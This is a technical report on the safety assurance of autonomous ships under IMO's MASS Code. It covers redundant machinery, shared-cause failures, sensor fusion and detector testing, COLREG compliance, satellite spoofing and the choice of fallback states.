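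Repair records are a sensible substitute for failure records, but they also reflect the habits of the engineers who did the repairs. A cautious engineer may replace a part that would have lasted another month, which makes the machinery look less reliable than it is. An engineer who cleans a filter on his rounds may prevent a failure, which makes the machinery look more reliable than it would be without a crew. An applicant who uses this method should check the result by running the real engine room for several weeks with the engineers on board but not intervening.

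### What the MASS Code requires of the machinery

IMO states that machinery and electrical installations should remain available, "including backup functions", and should support the ship in normal operation, fallback states and emergencies. The Code doesn't specify a number of engines. The installations should also tolerate the loss of the link to shore. An engine that needs regular commands from a remote operator to keep running would not meet this.

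A spare pump can fail unnoticed while it stands idle. The Code gives loss of redundancy as an example of what should raise an alert. To detect that loss, the ship will probably have to start its spares regularly and check that they work.

In an emergency, essential systems should have power for as long as SOLAS specifies, which is 18 hours for most emergency services on a cargo ship. That period suits a ship whose crew can try to restore the main supply and abandon ship if they fail. A tug making 12 knots covers 216 nautical miles in 18 hours, so an unmanned ship farther than that from the tug could meet the rule and still lose its lights and radio before the tug arrived. For an ocean route, the Administration should ask for a period based on the distance to help.

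The Code's fire requirements depend on whether a compartment is directly linked to the control of the ship. After a fire in one directly linked compartment, the ship should either remain under control or enter a fallback state. A ship with a single engine room could therefore comply if it can lose the whole room and still reach a safe fallback state. A fire confined to a compartment with no direct link to control should cause neither a loss of control nor a fallback state. A storeroom that contains a steering cable could belong in either group, so the applicant and the Administration should agree on a list of compartments early.

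The ship should have one means of detecting a fire and an independent means of confirming it, such as a heat sensor and a camera. People ashore should be able to operate each active fire protection measure separately. Many ships put out engine-room fires with carbon dioxide, which would also suffocate anyone inside, so a crew must make sure everyone is out before releasing it. An unmanned ship can release the gas at once, but it still loses the engines in that room and may have no gas left if the fire restarts.

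If propulsion fails completely, the ship needs a way to stop drifting. The Code calls for anchors that software or a remote operator can release in fallback states and emergencies. IMO also extends the SOLAS rule on emergency towing arrangements to every autonomous ship. Until now, that rule has mainly required large tankers to carry special equipment. A tug's crew usually relies on someone on the drifting ship to handle the towline, so if there is no other quick way to deploy the towing gear, it should be possible to activate the gear remotely or automatically.

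### Rules that already require a ship to survive a failure

Some conventional ships already have to keep working after a serious failure, and an applicant can borrow from their rules. Examples include ships with dynamic positioning, which uses thrusters to hold a vessel in place, often beside an oil platform. Classification societies also award optional labels, called notations, to ships with redundant machinery. The two ABS notations in the table are typical.

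| Rule | Ships | Failure to survive | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic positioning class 2 | Offshore vessels | Any one active component, such as a generator or thruster | Holding position |
| Dynamic positioning class 3 | Offshore vessels doing the most hazardous work | Any one component, or fire or flooding in any one compartment | Holding position |
| Safe return to port | Larger passenger ships built since July 2010 | A fire of limited extent, or flooding of one watertight compartment | Propulsion, steering and basic services for the people on board |
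| ABS notation R2 | Ships whose owners choose it | One failure in an engine, propeller or steering system | Some propulsion and steering |
| ABS notation R2-S | Ships whose owners choose it | The same, or fire or flooding in one machinery space | Some propulsion and steering |

Class 3 is the best model for separating equipment, because it covers the loss of a whole compartment. But it is meant to give an offshore vessel enough time to stop work safely, for example by bringing up divers, and doesn't show that the remaining half of the machinery would last another ten days. Safe return to port covers the voyage home, but it relies on a crew who can restore some systems by hand.

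All of these rules test a ship in full working order against a single failure. They don't specify how likely that failure is, or how likely a second one is before the ship reaches port. This gap is tolerable with engineers on board, because they start repairing the first failure straight away.

Equipment in separate engine rooms can still fail from a shared cause. In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway with nearly 1,400 people on board. Its engines were in two engine rooms, but all the running generators shut down as the ship pitched and rolled because their tanks held too little lubricating oil, which engineers routinely top up. The engineers restored enough power to keep the ship off the rocks. Eriksen cites the incident to show how hard shared failures are to predict.

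### Two propulsion lines on a 14-day voyage

Suppose an autonomous ship has two propulsion lines, each with its own engine, shaft and propeller. Both run throughout a 14-day voyage, or 336 hours, and either is enough to bring the ship home. Nobody can repair anything before port. If each line has a mean time between failures of 2,000 hours, the chance that a given line fails during the voyage is

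1 − exp(−336/2,000) = 0.155.

If the lines fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.155², or 2.4 percent.

If a tenth of each line's failures came from causes that stop both lines at once, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of a shared failure during the voyage would be 1 − exp(−0.1 × 336/2,000), or 1.7 percent. The other nine tenths, which are independent, would stop both lines on 2.0 percent of voyages. Allowing for the small overlap, both lines would stop on 3.6 percent of voyages.

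| Mean time between failures of each line | Chance of losing both, all failures independent | Chance of losing both, a tenth shared | Part of the total due to shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 2.4% (1 voyage in 42) | 3.6% (1 in 28) | 46% |
| 20,000 hours | 0.03% (1 in 3,600) | 0.19% (1 in 525) | 88% |

Both failure intervals are illustrative, not measured. Making each line ten times as reliable cuts the chance of losing both by a factor of 86 if failures are independent, but by a factor of only 19 if a tenth of failures are shared. In the second case, shared causes account for nearly all of the remaining chance of losing both lines, and their proportion grows as components become more reliable.

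Reducing shared failures would therefore lower the risk more than adding a third line exposed to the same shared causes. At 20,000 hours, the third line would reduce the chance of losing everything from 0.19 to 0.17 percent, while halving the proportion of shared failures, from a tenth to a twentieth, would reduce it to 0.11 percent. Eriksen also found that, for a pair of pumps with one running and one on standby, shared failures contributed more to the total risk than independent ones, even when only 1 percent of failures were shared.

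Shorter voyages help only against independent failures. Eriksen calculated that two pumps are almost fourteen times as likely to both fail independently on one 14-day voyage as on fourteen one-day voyages with repairs in between. An extra port call could therefore help a lot on a ship whose main problem is worn components, but it would do almost nothing for one whose main problem is a shared fuel supply.

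Of the assumptions behind this result, ignoring repair most affects the comparison with a conventional ship. If engineers could repair a failed line in 24 hours on average, the chance of losing both lines to independent failures at 2,000 hours would fall from 2.4 percent to about 0.4 percent. Taking the engineers off the ship therefore makes this kind of double failure about six times as likely, even with the same machinery. Engineers can also recover from some shared failures, as they did on *Viking Sky*.

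A ship that makes 20 voyages a year, with a 0.19 percent chance of losing both lines on each voyage, loses all propulsion about once in 26 years. The earlier division of the target allows lost power and propulsion to cause 0.0002 collisions a year, so no more than about 1 in 190 of these losses may end in a collision. At 2,000 hours, the ship would lose all propulsion about every 17 months, and the limit would be 1 in 3,600, which would be hard to meet for a ship that regularly enters busy harbours.

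### Choosing the machinery

Most large cargo ships have one slow diesel engine that turns one propeller directly. This is efficient, but a single failure can stop the ship. Two smaller engines with separate shafts and propellers remove that weakness. The owner pays for the second set of equipment and its maintenance, and usually for a little more fuel, because two small propellers tend to be less efficient than one large one.

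In a diesel-electric ship, several generators supply electric motors that turn the propellers. If one of four generators fails, the ship loses only a quarter of its power, and the generators don't have to be near the propellers. But roughly a tenth of the engines' output is lost between the generators and the propellers. A ship that would otherwise burn 20 tonnes of fuel a day therefore burns about 2 tonnes more, or 28 tonnes over a 14-day voyage.

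Diesel-electric machinery also has a shared weak point, the switchboard that connects everything. The designer can split it in two and keep the halves disconnected at sea, so that a short circuit blacks out only one half. Each half then needs its own generator running all the time, often at low load, which uses more fuel and adds engine running hours.

Batteries remove the fuel system and most of the moving parts. They suit a short route like *Yara Birkeland*'s but are too heavy for a long voyage. A ship that uses 5 megawatts for 14 days needs 1,680 megawatt-hours, and at 10 kilograms per kilowatt-hour its batteries would weigh 16,800 tonnes.

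A ship with two separate engine rooms can keep running if a fire or flood disables everything in one. The second room takes up cargo space and adds the expense of another set of pumps, ventilation and firefighting equipment. Part of this expense is wasted if both rooms draw fuel from one tank, take in cooling water through one inlet or run the same faulty control software.

Burning lighter distillate fuel instead of heavy fuel oil also reduces the work at sea. Heavy fuel oil has to be heated and cleaned before an engine can burn it, and the cleaning leaves sludge. Distillate avoids most of this but costs more. At an assumed premium of $200 a tonne, a ship that burns 20 tonnes a day for 280 days a year would pay an extra $1.1 million a year. Any fuel can be contaminated, so the two engines should draw from separate tanks filled from different deliveries. This takes some extra pipework and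 planning, but it is probably the cheapest way to remove a shared cause of failure.

Steering needs separate requirements because a failed rudder can push the ship off course, while a stopped engine only removes thrust. If one of two rudders jams at full angle, the other may be too weak to keep the ship straight. The requirements should cover how often a rudder may fail and the position in which it fails. They should also include a test in which one rudder jams at full angle while the ship is moving at its normal speed.

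## Making lookout and collision avoidance dependable

A ship with working engines and rudders can still hit another vessel if its autonomous navigation system fails to detect that vessel or select a sensible manoeuvre in time. The system can go wrong at any point between the first radar echo and the movement of the rudder.

### From the first echo to the turn

Suppose a small container ship is heading north at 12 knots on a clear afternoon. A coaster, also making 12 knots, is 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, heading west. Two people in a kayak are drifting a kilometre ahead of the container ship. If neither ship changes course or speed, the container ship will reach the kayak in under three minutes and the coaster in 20.

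Radar easily detects a small cargo ship, but a kayak sits low and reflects radio waves weakly, so its echo can be lost among the echoes from waves. Radar software removes wave echoes by ignoring any echo weaker than a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more kayaks but also lets through more wave echoes. If the radar divides the sea into 500,000 cells and sweeps them 24 times a minute, a false alarm rate of one in a million per cell on each sweep still produces 12 false alarms a minute on average.

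Other sensors help to tell real objects from false ones. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) list day and night cameras, laser scanners and sound detectors in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. Sound detectors matter because COLREG requires a lookout by hearing as well as by sight, and in fog a horn may be the first sign of another ship.

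The coaster probably also broadcasts its identity, position and course through the automatic identification system (AIS). SOLAS requires AIS on all passenger ships, on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. Kayaks don't need it, so a lack of AIS signals never shows that the water is clear. An approved surveyor or testing firm must test each AIS unit once a year. Amendments that IMO adopted in May 2026 extend this test to a newer radio system, VDES, from 2028. The test would find a badly connected unit, but not one that starts sending a false position after the test.

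Fusion software then has to match the echoes, images and broadcasts that come from the same object. If a camera points one degree off its assumed direction, the coaster's image will be about 180 metres from its radar echo, and the software may record two ships. The designer also has to choose how many detectors must agree before the software reports an object. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 10 percent of objects. Accepting a report from either one cuts the misses to 1 percent but keeps the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree removes most false alarms but raises the misses to 19 percent.

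For each object, the system predicts the closest point of approach. If r is the other vessel's position relative to the ship and v its relative velocity, the time to that point and the distance at it are

t = −(r · v) / |v|² and d = |r + vt|.

For the coaster, t is 20 minutes and d is zero, which means a collision. But if the system misjudges the coaster's course by 5 degrees, it may calculate that the ships will pass about 460 metres apart. With five minutes to go, the same error changes the calculated distance by only about 115 metres. The system should therefore give the uncertainty of each prediction, especially early on, when there is still plenty of room to turn.

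The coaster is on the container ship's starboard side, so under COLREG the container ship has to give way, normally by turning to starboard. The autopilot and steering gear carry out the turn, which may be slower than planned in shallow water or with a heavy cargo.

| Step | What can go wrong | How the system could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Waves or rain hide a weak echo | Check that buoys at known positions still appear |
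| Cameras | Salt, glare or fog hides part of the view | Compare overlapping cameras, and look for radar echoes with no matching image |
| Position and AIS | A receiver gives a false position | Measure the distance to the coast by radar |
| Fusion | One object becomes two, or two become one | Flag tracks that jump or that only one sensor supports |
| Prediction | The other vessel turns | Compare each new position with the predicted one |
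| Choice of action | The turn creates a new danger | Have a separate program recalculate the closest approach to every object |
| Execution | The ship doesn't turn as ordered | Compare the rudder angle and heading with the order |

Nearly all these checks work by comparison, so if no sensor has detected the kayak, they have nothing to compare and the system will report that everything is normal.

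### What the MASS Code requires of navigation and software

Chapter 16 of the Code divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. For situational awareness, the system should continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation and predict how the situation will develop. Its avoiding action should comply with COLREG, be timely, stay within safe operating limits and be based on a risk assessment. It should also not lead to another situation with intolerable risk.

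If the navigation system fails, there should be another way to operate the ship safely. The ship should also have an override that is simple, works immediately and is independent of the system it controls. A stop button that sends its signal through the navigation computer would not be independent, because it would stop working if the computer froze.

The master has to check and approve the voyage plan and any change to it. The more sensible reading of this is that the plan includes limits for deviations, and the system may avoid traffic within them without new approval. IMO mentions such limits in the requirements for following the route. A strict reading could make the ship wait for approval before it turns away from a kayak. The applicant should put the limits in the concept of operations, because a ship that keeps reaching them will keep calling the master.

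Under Chapter 10, developers should define their software's operational design domain and keep testing the software throughout its life. They should also prevent unintended bias, which in a lookout system could mean poor detection of craft that were rare in the training images. The requirement that software be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making is harder to meet, because nobody can trace a neural network's output through millions of numbers to a reason that a master could check. The chapter connects explainability with auditable methods, data sources and design records, which a developer can supply. The Administration decides whether these are enough for a neural network.

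Neither chapter includes a detection range, a permitted rate of missed objects or a minimum passing distance, so the applicant has to propose them.

### How a trained detector misses a kayak

Most camera systems detect objects with a neural network. People mark the ships, buoys and boats in many images, and a training program adjusts the network until its output matches the marks. Because the network learns from these examples instead of written rules, it can recognise kayaks it has never been shown, but no one can list in advance the ones it will miss.

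The simplest limit on what a camera can detect is the object's size in the image. If a camera's 60-degree view is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees. At 1,000 metres, a 5-metre kayak seen from the side is about nine pixels long. Seen from behind, it is roughly one pixel wide, which is too little for any detector to identify. A lens with a 15-degree view makes the kayak four times as wide in the image, but the ship then needs four cameras to cover the same 60 degrees.

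In fog, objects lose most of their contrast well before they reach the limit of visibility. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 2 percent of its contrast with the background. With a visibility of 2,000 metres, a kayak 1,000 metres away keeps about 14 percent. Reflections from a low sun can also overload a camera's pixels in the direction the ship is going. The system can predict glare from the time and the ship's heading, and can measure fog by checking how far away the cameras still detect objects that appear on radar. It can then recognise that it has left its design domain, as IMO requires, and the ship can slow down.

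Conditions missing from the training data are harder to recognise. A network trained on summer images from the Oslofjord may do badly in sea ice or around fishing boats with unfamiliar shapes. Developers can add a monitor that compares new images with the training set and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Such a monitor is more likely to react to a snow-covered lens, which changes the whole image, than to an unusual kayak that occupies only a few pixels.

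The network's own confidence score is a poor safeguard. Detectors usually attach a score such as 0.99 to each object, but this means a 99 percent chance of being right only if the developer has tested and corrected the scores. If 50 of 1,000 objects that the network labels "timber" with a score of 0.99 are really kayaks, those labels are right only 95 percent of the time. Even corrected scores may become unreliable in new conditions. A rule that calls the remote operator whenever confidence is low also won't help if the network overlooks a kayak completely, because an undetected kayak has no score.

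### Why nine images out of ten can be too few

Developers usually report how a detector performs on a set of images. Recall is the proportion of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the proportion of its detections that are correct. Mean average precision, a common summary, combines the two over a range of settings and averages the result over the types of object. This score doesn't account for distance, so a missed ferry has the same weight at 500 metres as at 5 kilometres.

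Scores for small craft can understate a detector's real performance. A detection often counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector places a 9-by-4-pixel box two pixels too far right and one pixel too low, the overlap is 41 percent and the detection counts as a miss, although it would be accurate enough to steer by. The same error on a 300-by-100-pixel box leaves an overlap of 97 percent.

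An error in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the ship needs 15 seconds to confirm the kayak, 5 seconds to plan and 80 seconds to turn clear. At 12 knots it travels about 620 metres in those 100 seconds, so the detector has to find the kayak while it is still at least that far away. If the detector starts looking at 1,000 metres, it has about a minute to do so. Suppose it examines 20 images in that minute and misses kayaks in 10 percent of all images.

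| How the misses occur | Images missed | Kayaks missed in all 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| At random, independently in each image | 10% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 1 kayak in 20 is hard to detect, and the detector misses it in 95% of images; it misses the others in 5.5% | 10% | 1 in 56 |
| The detector always misses 1 kayak in 10 and never misses the others | 10% | 1 in 10 |

All three detectors would have the same recall on the images, but the first would be close to perfect and the last would be unacceptable. Real detectors are likely to be closer to the lower rows, because whatever hides a kayak in one image, such as its colour or the sun behind it, is usually still there three seconds later. For the same reason, taking more images per second hardly helps.

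Testing a detector on twenty thousand images of ten kayaks is much closer to running ten tests than twenty thousand. Developers should also keep all the images of one kayak in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the detector is tested on a kayak it has already seen in training.

The requirement should therefore be stated per encounter. For example, it could require the system to detect a kayak at least 620 metres ahead in 999 of 1,000 encounters in daylight, with waves up to 1 metre and visibility above 5 kilometres. This allows one failure per 1,000 encounters, the rate assumed for navigation in the earlier calculation of 2,000 encounters a year. A separate figure for each type of craft and each kind of weather would prevent good results with ferries from hiding poor results with kayaks.

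The Code calls for at least 30 days of logs, but these won't record a kayak that the system failed to detect. To find and learn from such misses in service, an owner must also keep the original camera and radar recordings and have someone search them, perhaps with a slower but better detector ashore.

### Why COLREG is hard to test against

Some COLREG rules are precise. For example, a ship is overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam, the line at right angles to the other ship's length. But most of the rules are less precise and use phrases such as "safe speed" and "in ample time". Under one of them, an action to avoid collision should be large enough for the other ship to notice.

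An engineer can replace these phrases with numbers. A rule for the coaster might be that whenever the predicted passing distance is under 1 nautical mile, the ship must turn at least 30 degrees to starboard no later than ten minutes before the closest approach. Software can check whether the ship follows this rule in thousands of simulated encounters. But a passing distance of 1 mile may be modest in the open ocean and impossible in a busy strait, so someone has to choose and justify separate numbers for each area.

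COLREG also requires the precautions called for by the ordinary practice of seamen, and allows a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A program could therefore follow every other rule and still fail to take the precautions required. No finite list of tests covers good seamanship. For example, the steering rules don't specify whether a ship or a paddled craft such as a kayak should give way, so avoiding a collision depends on the ship behaving sensibly.

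The ship that has the right to continue must also judge when to act. It has to keep its course and speed at first, may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action, and must act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. An officer judges what is "apparent" from experience, the radio, or the way the other ship is moving, but a program needs a set time or distance. If the program acts too early, the ship may turn just as the other one gives way, and if it acts too late, there may not be enough room left to avoid a collision.

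The rules can contradict each other when several ships meet at once. Suppose a tanker is now also approaching the container ship from its port side. The tanker has to give way, so the container ship should keep its course and speed. But the coaster to starboard requires it to turn or slow down. The rules are clear for two ships but don't set an order of priority for three. Experienced officers often avoid the conflict by changing speed long before any risk exists, when there is not yet any rule compliance to test.

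In restricted visibility, ships that are not in sight of one another follow a different rule, under which neither has the right to continue. COLREG treats two ships as in sight only when one can be observed visually from the other. Whether detection by an infrared camera counts as visual observation is debatable, so in thin fog the autonomous ship might apply one set of rules while the coaster applies the other.

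It seems best to divide the specification between automatic tests and expert review. The tests can enforce the clear prohibitions and measure passing distances and the timing of each turn. Experienced navigators can then review a sample of the remaining encounters without knowing whether a person or a program was steering. The navigators will disagree with one another, as they would about human officers, but reviewing both lets the Administration compare the autonomous ship with a conventional one.

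### A planner that calculates risk as it searches

Under the Code, avoiding action should be based on an assessment of risk. Gezer and colleagues have built a path planner that assesses risk as it grows a tree of possible routes from the ship's position. At points along each new branch, it uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to estimate how likely a collision or grounding is and how severe it would be. The network's inputs include water depth, distance to shore, traffic, and the time and distance of the closest approach to other vessels.

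The planner turns these probabilities into one score between 0 and 1. Each level of harm has a weight: 0 for negligible, then 4, 16, 64 and 256 for catastrophic, which covers a death, the loss of the ship or a large oil spill. The score for each type of accident is the average weight divided by 256. If a collision scores r₁ and a grounding r₂, the total is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

For example, a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic collision scores 0.02 and a 20 percent chance of a critical grounding scores 0.05, for a combined score of 0.069. The planner rejects any branch on which the combined score exceeds 0.15 at any sampled point, even if the branch's average is low. It then searches the remaining routes for the best combination of short distance, low accumulated risk and gentle turns.

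The team tested the planner in a simulated entry to the Norwegian port of Kristiansund, with a ship modelled on a 36-metre research vessel moving at 3 metres per second. It had 16.7 seconds to finish each plan, the time the ship took to travel 50 metres. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, and a tree of up to about 1,640 points met the deadline. The number of calculations grows with the square of the tree's size, so at 12 knots, where the deadline would halve, the tree would shrink to about 1,140 points.

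These results show that a ship can recalculate risk quickly enough to use it for steering, but the study gives no collision or success rate for the planner. Gezer and colleagues set the network's weights themselves and did not calibrate them against accidents, so a score of 0.15 can't be read as a 15 percent probability. If it could, the limit would allow a point with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, provided there was no other risk there. An applicant could not compare the score with a target in collisions per year.

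The planner also ignores COLREG, so it may pass another vessel on the forbidden side. It assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed, and when several are near, it considers only the one with the smallest predicted passing distance. With the coaster and the tanker both approaching, it could plan around one and overlook the other. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss a short dangerous stretch on the longest branches, where it samples the risk only every 50 metres. The tree may prove more useful than the routes, because it stores the reasons for each score. A remote operator can see on a map whether the planner avoided an area because of shallow water or traffic, and chapter 10 of the Code calls for this kind of explanation.

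### When the satellite position is wrong

Much of the navigation system can fail at once because it relies on satellite positioning. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Either can affect the ship's own position, the chart display, the position it broadcasts by AIS and the AIS positions of every other ship nearby. Many systems on board also take their time from the satellites. A second receiver of the same type won't help, since the interference reaches both.

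In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, in a part of the Red Sea where interference was affecting many ships, after its AIS track had shown impossible jumps. In June 2025 the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz, also during heavy interference. In an early statement, the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Interference in the area doesn't prove that it caused either accident. A false position can contribute directly to a grounding, but crews in good visibility can still use radar and their eyes to avoid a collision.

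Avoiding a collision requires the other vessel's position relative to the ship, which radar measures without satellites. A navigation system still depends on satellites if it needs AIS or absolute positions to combine its sensors' data. Engineers can test for this dependence by disconnecting the satellite receivers during a trial and checking that the ship still avoids other vessels.

To avoid grounding, the ship needs an accurate position on the chart. It can estimate its position from its heading and speed, but the error grows with time. If the speed is wrong by 0.3 knots, the position is wrong by 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 kilometres) after two hours. This error also limits how well the ship can detect spoofing. A jump of 10 miles is obvious, but a false position that drifts away at only 0.3 knots can easily look like the effect of a current.

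Radar measurements of a charted coastline are a better check. A ship can take them in most places where it could run aground, but not beside a low reef or a sandbank far from land. Near those hazards, it can compare the measured depth with the chart, use a positioning system with transmitters on land if one exists, or keep farther away. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal to supplement a ship's sensors with sensors on shore. The ship could then get its position from a harbour radar, as long as the radio link works.

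The Code requires consideration of foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, which clearly include interference with satellite signals, and its security chapter calls for a means of detecting such interference. The operational envelope should therefore specify how long the ship may continue without a trusted satellite position, with a shorter limit near the coast.

### What classification societies ask of learned components

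IACS (2026) regards the lack of clear requirements as the main obstacle to autonomous ships and is preparing new recommendations. Until now, developers have mostly had to agree requirements case by case. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, most of them from DNV, found that this led to inconsistent interpretations of how safe the ships were expected to be and a lot of extra engineering work.

DNV's AROS class notations took effect on 1 January 2025 and cover navigation, engineering, safety and operations separately. According to DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) means that software advises the navigator in parts of the voyage and navigates under supervision in others, and that the ship can be controlled both from on board and from elsewhere. Applicants must meet functional requirements, such as the ability to respond to abnormal events, and complete a risk-based qualification of the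 concept and its systems. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains that the qualification is needed because there are many new designs that fixed requirements can't fully cover.

DNV has a separate recommended practice for learned components in any industry, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). Under it, the developer draws up requirements for the particular use and shows how the system meets them. Hafver's *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (2025) presents this as a chain of claims, arguments and evidence, with every assumption stated. In the kayak example, the claim might be that the ship detects kayaks in time in daylight. The evidence would be results for each encounter, and one assumption would be that the waves stay below 1 metre. Hafver also distinguishes between testing the AI and testing the system that contains it. A detector can pass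 its own tests and still fail on the ship, for instance because the fusion software discards any object that the radar hasn't confirmed.

The French classification society Bureau Veritas also covers data, robustness and computer vision in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a guidance note. The Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass) argues in *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* (2026) that AI used for collision awareness needs the same independent assurance as other safety-critical systems. The Council of the EU has published a proposal for IMO to develop a recommendation on performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment. Such standards could give suppliers a common detection test, which would help them more than another general principle.

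DNV's practice also calls for renewed assurance when a system changes, for example through retraining. This is necessary because retraining can raise a detector's overall detection rate while making it worse in conditions that matter for safety. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 kayaks, 100 of them against the sun. Before retraining, it finds 855 of the 900 in good light and 80 of the 100 against the sun. Afterwards, it finds 882 and 60. The overall detection rate rises from 93.5 to 94.2 percent, but the detector misses twice as many kayaks against the sun, so a ship sailing west in the evening would be less safe after the update.

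## Choosing what the ship does when it cannot continue normally

Even a ship with good detectors and engines will sometimes leave its operational envelope, perhaps because of fog or a stopped propeller. Its designers have to choose a fallback state in advance. A stopped ship may be in more danger than one that keeps moving slowly, so stopping is not always the best choice.

### What happens to a stopped ship

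A stopped ship drifts with the wind and current, often at a knot or two, and its rudder has almost no effect because hardly any water flows past it. It tends to lie side-on to the waves, which makes it roll heavily and may shift its cargo. In a narrow channel, it blocks the ships behind it, which may not be able to stop in time.

Anchoring keeps a ship from drifting, but another ship can still hit it. *Solong* ran into the anchored *Stena Immaculate*, and *Hafnia Nile* ran into the anchored *Ceres I*.

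Under COLREG, most other ships have to keep out of the way of a ship that is "not under command", meaning that exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require. At night it shows two red lights, one above the other. A ship with a dead engine clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a ship qualifies if its engine works and its navigation software has failed. The applicant should agree with the Administration on which lights the ship shows in each fallback state, because officers on other ships will use them to decide who gives way.

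### Six options

| Fallback state | What it needs | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Propulsion, steering and a lookout | Open water with room for others to pass | Below a few knots, the ship stops responding to its rudder |
| Hold position | Thrusters, a trusted position and plenty of power | Outside traffic lanes, in moderate wind and current | The wind overpowers the thrusters, or a false position makes them push the ship away |
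| Anchor | Anchor gear that works unattended, and a low speed | Shallow water with a firm seabed and no cables or pipelines | The anchor drags, or the ship is moving too fast for it to hold |
| Drift | Lights, radio and a way of tracking the drift | Open sea, hours from any hazard | The wind changes, or another ship fails to keep clear |
| Go to a refuge | Nearly everything that normal sailing needs | Coastal routes with suitable anchorages or berths | The original fault also affects the trip, or the refuge is full |
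| Hand over control | A link and a prepared operator, or somebody on board | Wherever the link is good enough | Nobody responds, or the operator sees the same wrong data |

Handing over control is only part of a fallback state, because the ship has to do something until a person takes over, and keep doing it if nobody does. Handover can also become unavailable when the ship needs it. For example, the Code calls for a separate means of cutting off the remote operations centre's control if an intruder gets in. Once that control is cut off, the ship should enter a fallback state unless people at another control location can take over.

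Going to a refuge is a good response to losing the link but a poor one to losing radar, because the ship needs to keep a lookout on the way. Drifting is suitable only where the ship has enough time before it reaches something, though designers may be tempted to list it as the last resort everywhere because it needs the least equipment.

### What the Code requires of a fallback state

The Code calls for a predefined fallback response for each fallback state, covering how the ship enters the state, stays in it safely and recovers from it. IMO asks only that this response be testable. But the applicant's plan for verifying the ship should cover fallback states, so the Administration can insist on a test before final approval.

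The ship's response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment until the ship is back in normal operation. The risk assessment should also show that the fallback state keeps the situation from getting worse and doesn't itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the result, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available "at any time during normal operations". This is demanding because a ship that can anchor or go to a refuge when it is in a sheltered bay can't anchor in deep water, where it may also be too far from any refuge. The designers therefore have to check which fallback states are available on every stretch of the route.

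Stopping the ship reduces one risk but creates others, so it needs to be compared with the alternatives. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS* recommends checking whether a safety measure creates new hazards, and it includes a simple scoring method that can be used for this comparison. An analyst gives each accident a frequency index and a severity index, each rising by one for every factor of ten, and adds them. In the procedure's example, an accident that happens once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships has a frequency index of 3, and one that kills several people has a severity index of 4, for a total of 7.

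Suppose a ship stops in a busy channel once a year, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a collision that kills several people. The risk index is 7. If the ship instead continues slowly to an anchorage outside the channel, and this cuts the chance of such a collision to 1 in 10,000, the index falls to 6.

A yearly average can make a dangerous state look acceptable because the ship is rarely in it. If the stop in the channel lasts ten hours, a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision averages 1 in 10,000 per hour. That is almost 900 times the hourly rate of a ship that has one serious collision in 1,000 years. The Code's limit applies to "being in a fallback state", so the hourly figure seems closer to the intended measure. An applicant should give both figures, since comparing the risk with the overall target requires the yearly one.

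A fallback state also has to last long enough. If a security incident cuts communications, the ship should be able to stay in its fallback state until secure communications and control return. IMO does not specify how long electrical power must last in a fallback state, whereas for emergencies it uses the periods in SOLAS. The applicant therefore has to propose a duration and justify it.

The record attached to the ship's safety certificate lists each fallback state with its entry conditions and response. It should also give any order in which the ship tries these states. Contingency plans, such as one for a dragging anchor, have their own list. The company's safety management system should include these plans, with procedures for getting help from shore.

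The Code sets no specific risk limit for a ship following a contingency plan. A designer could therefore reclassify a difficult case, such as a ship without power near a reef, from a fallback state to a contingency. The Administration can guard against this by asking how many times a year the ship would need each plan.

### Why a degraded state should not count as a fallback

Clause 9.6.2 of the Code calls reduced-performance operation a fallback state, in conflict with 8.3.3, and the difference matters most after a second failure.

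A ship with two engines may lose one and continue at 8 knots, as its envelope allows. If its designers call this a fallback state, they may provide no other for engine failure, leaving the ship without a fallback if the second engine fails. Calling it a degraded state makes it part of normal operation, so the ship still needs a fallback state that works after the second failure.

The ship should raise an alert whenever it enters a fallback state. If every small loss of performance counts as a fallback state, operators will get used to seeing the alert on ships that are in no danger. Designers should therefore follow 8.3.3 and reserve the term "fallback state" for a ship that has left its envelope.

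### Minimum risk conditions

Older guidance often uses the term "minimum risk condition" instead of "fallback state". Øie and colleagues define it as a state that is as safe as possible when a technical failure or human error prevents normal operation. This definition compares the state only with the alternatives, so a ship drifting towards rocks could qualify if it had no better option. It would not satisfy the Code's rules for a fallback state, because the risk would be intolerable. An applicant who reuses a list of minimum risk conditions from an earlier project should check each one against the Code's limit on risk.

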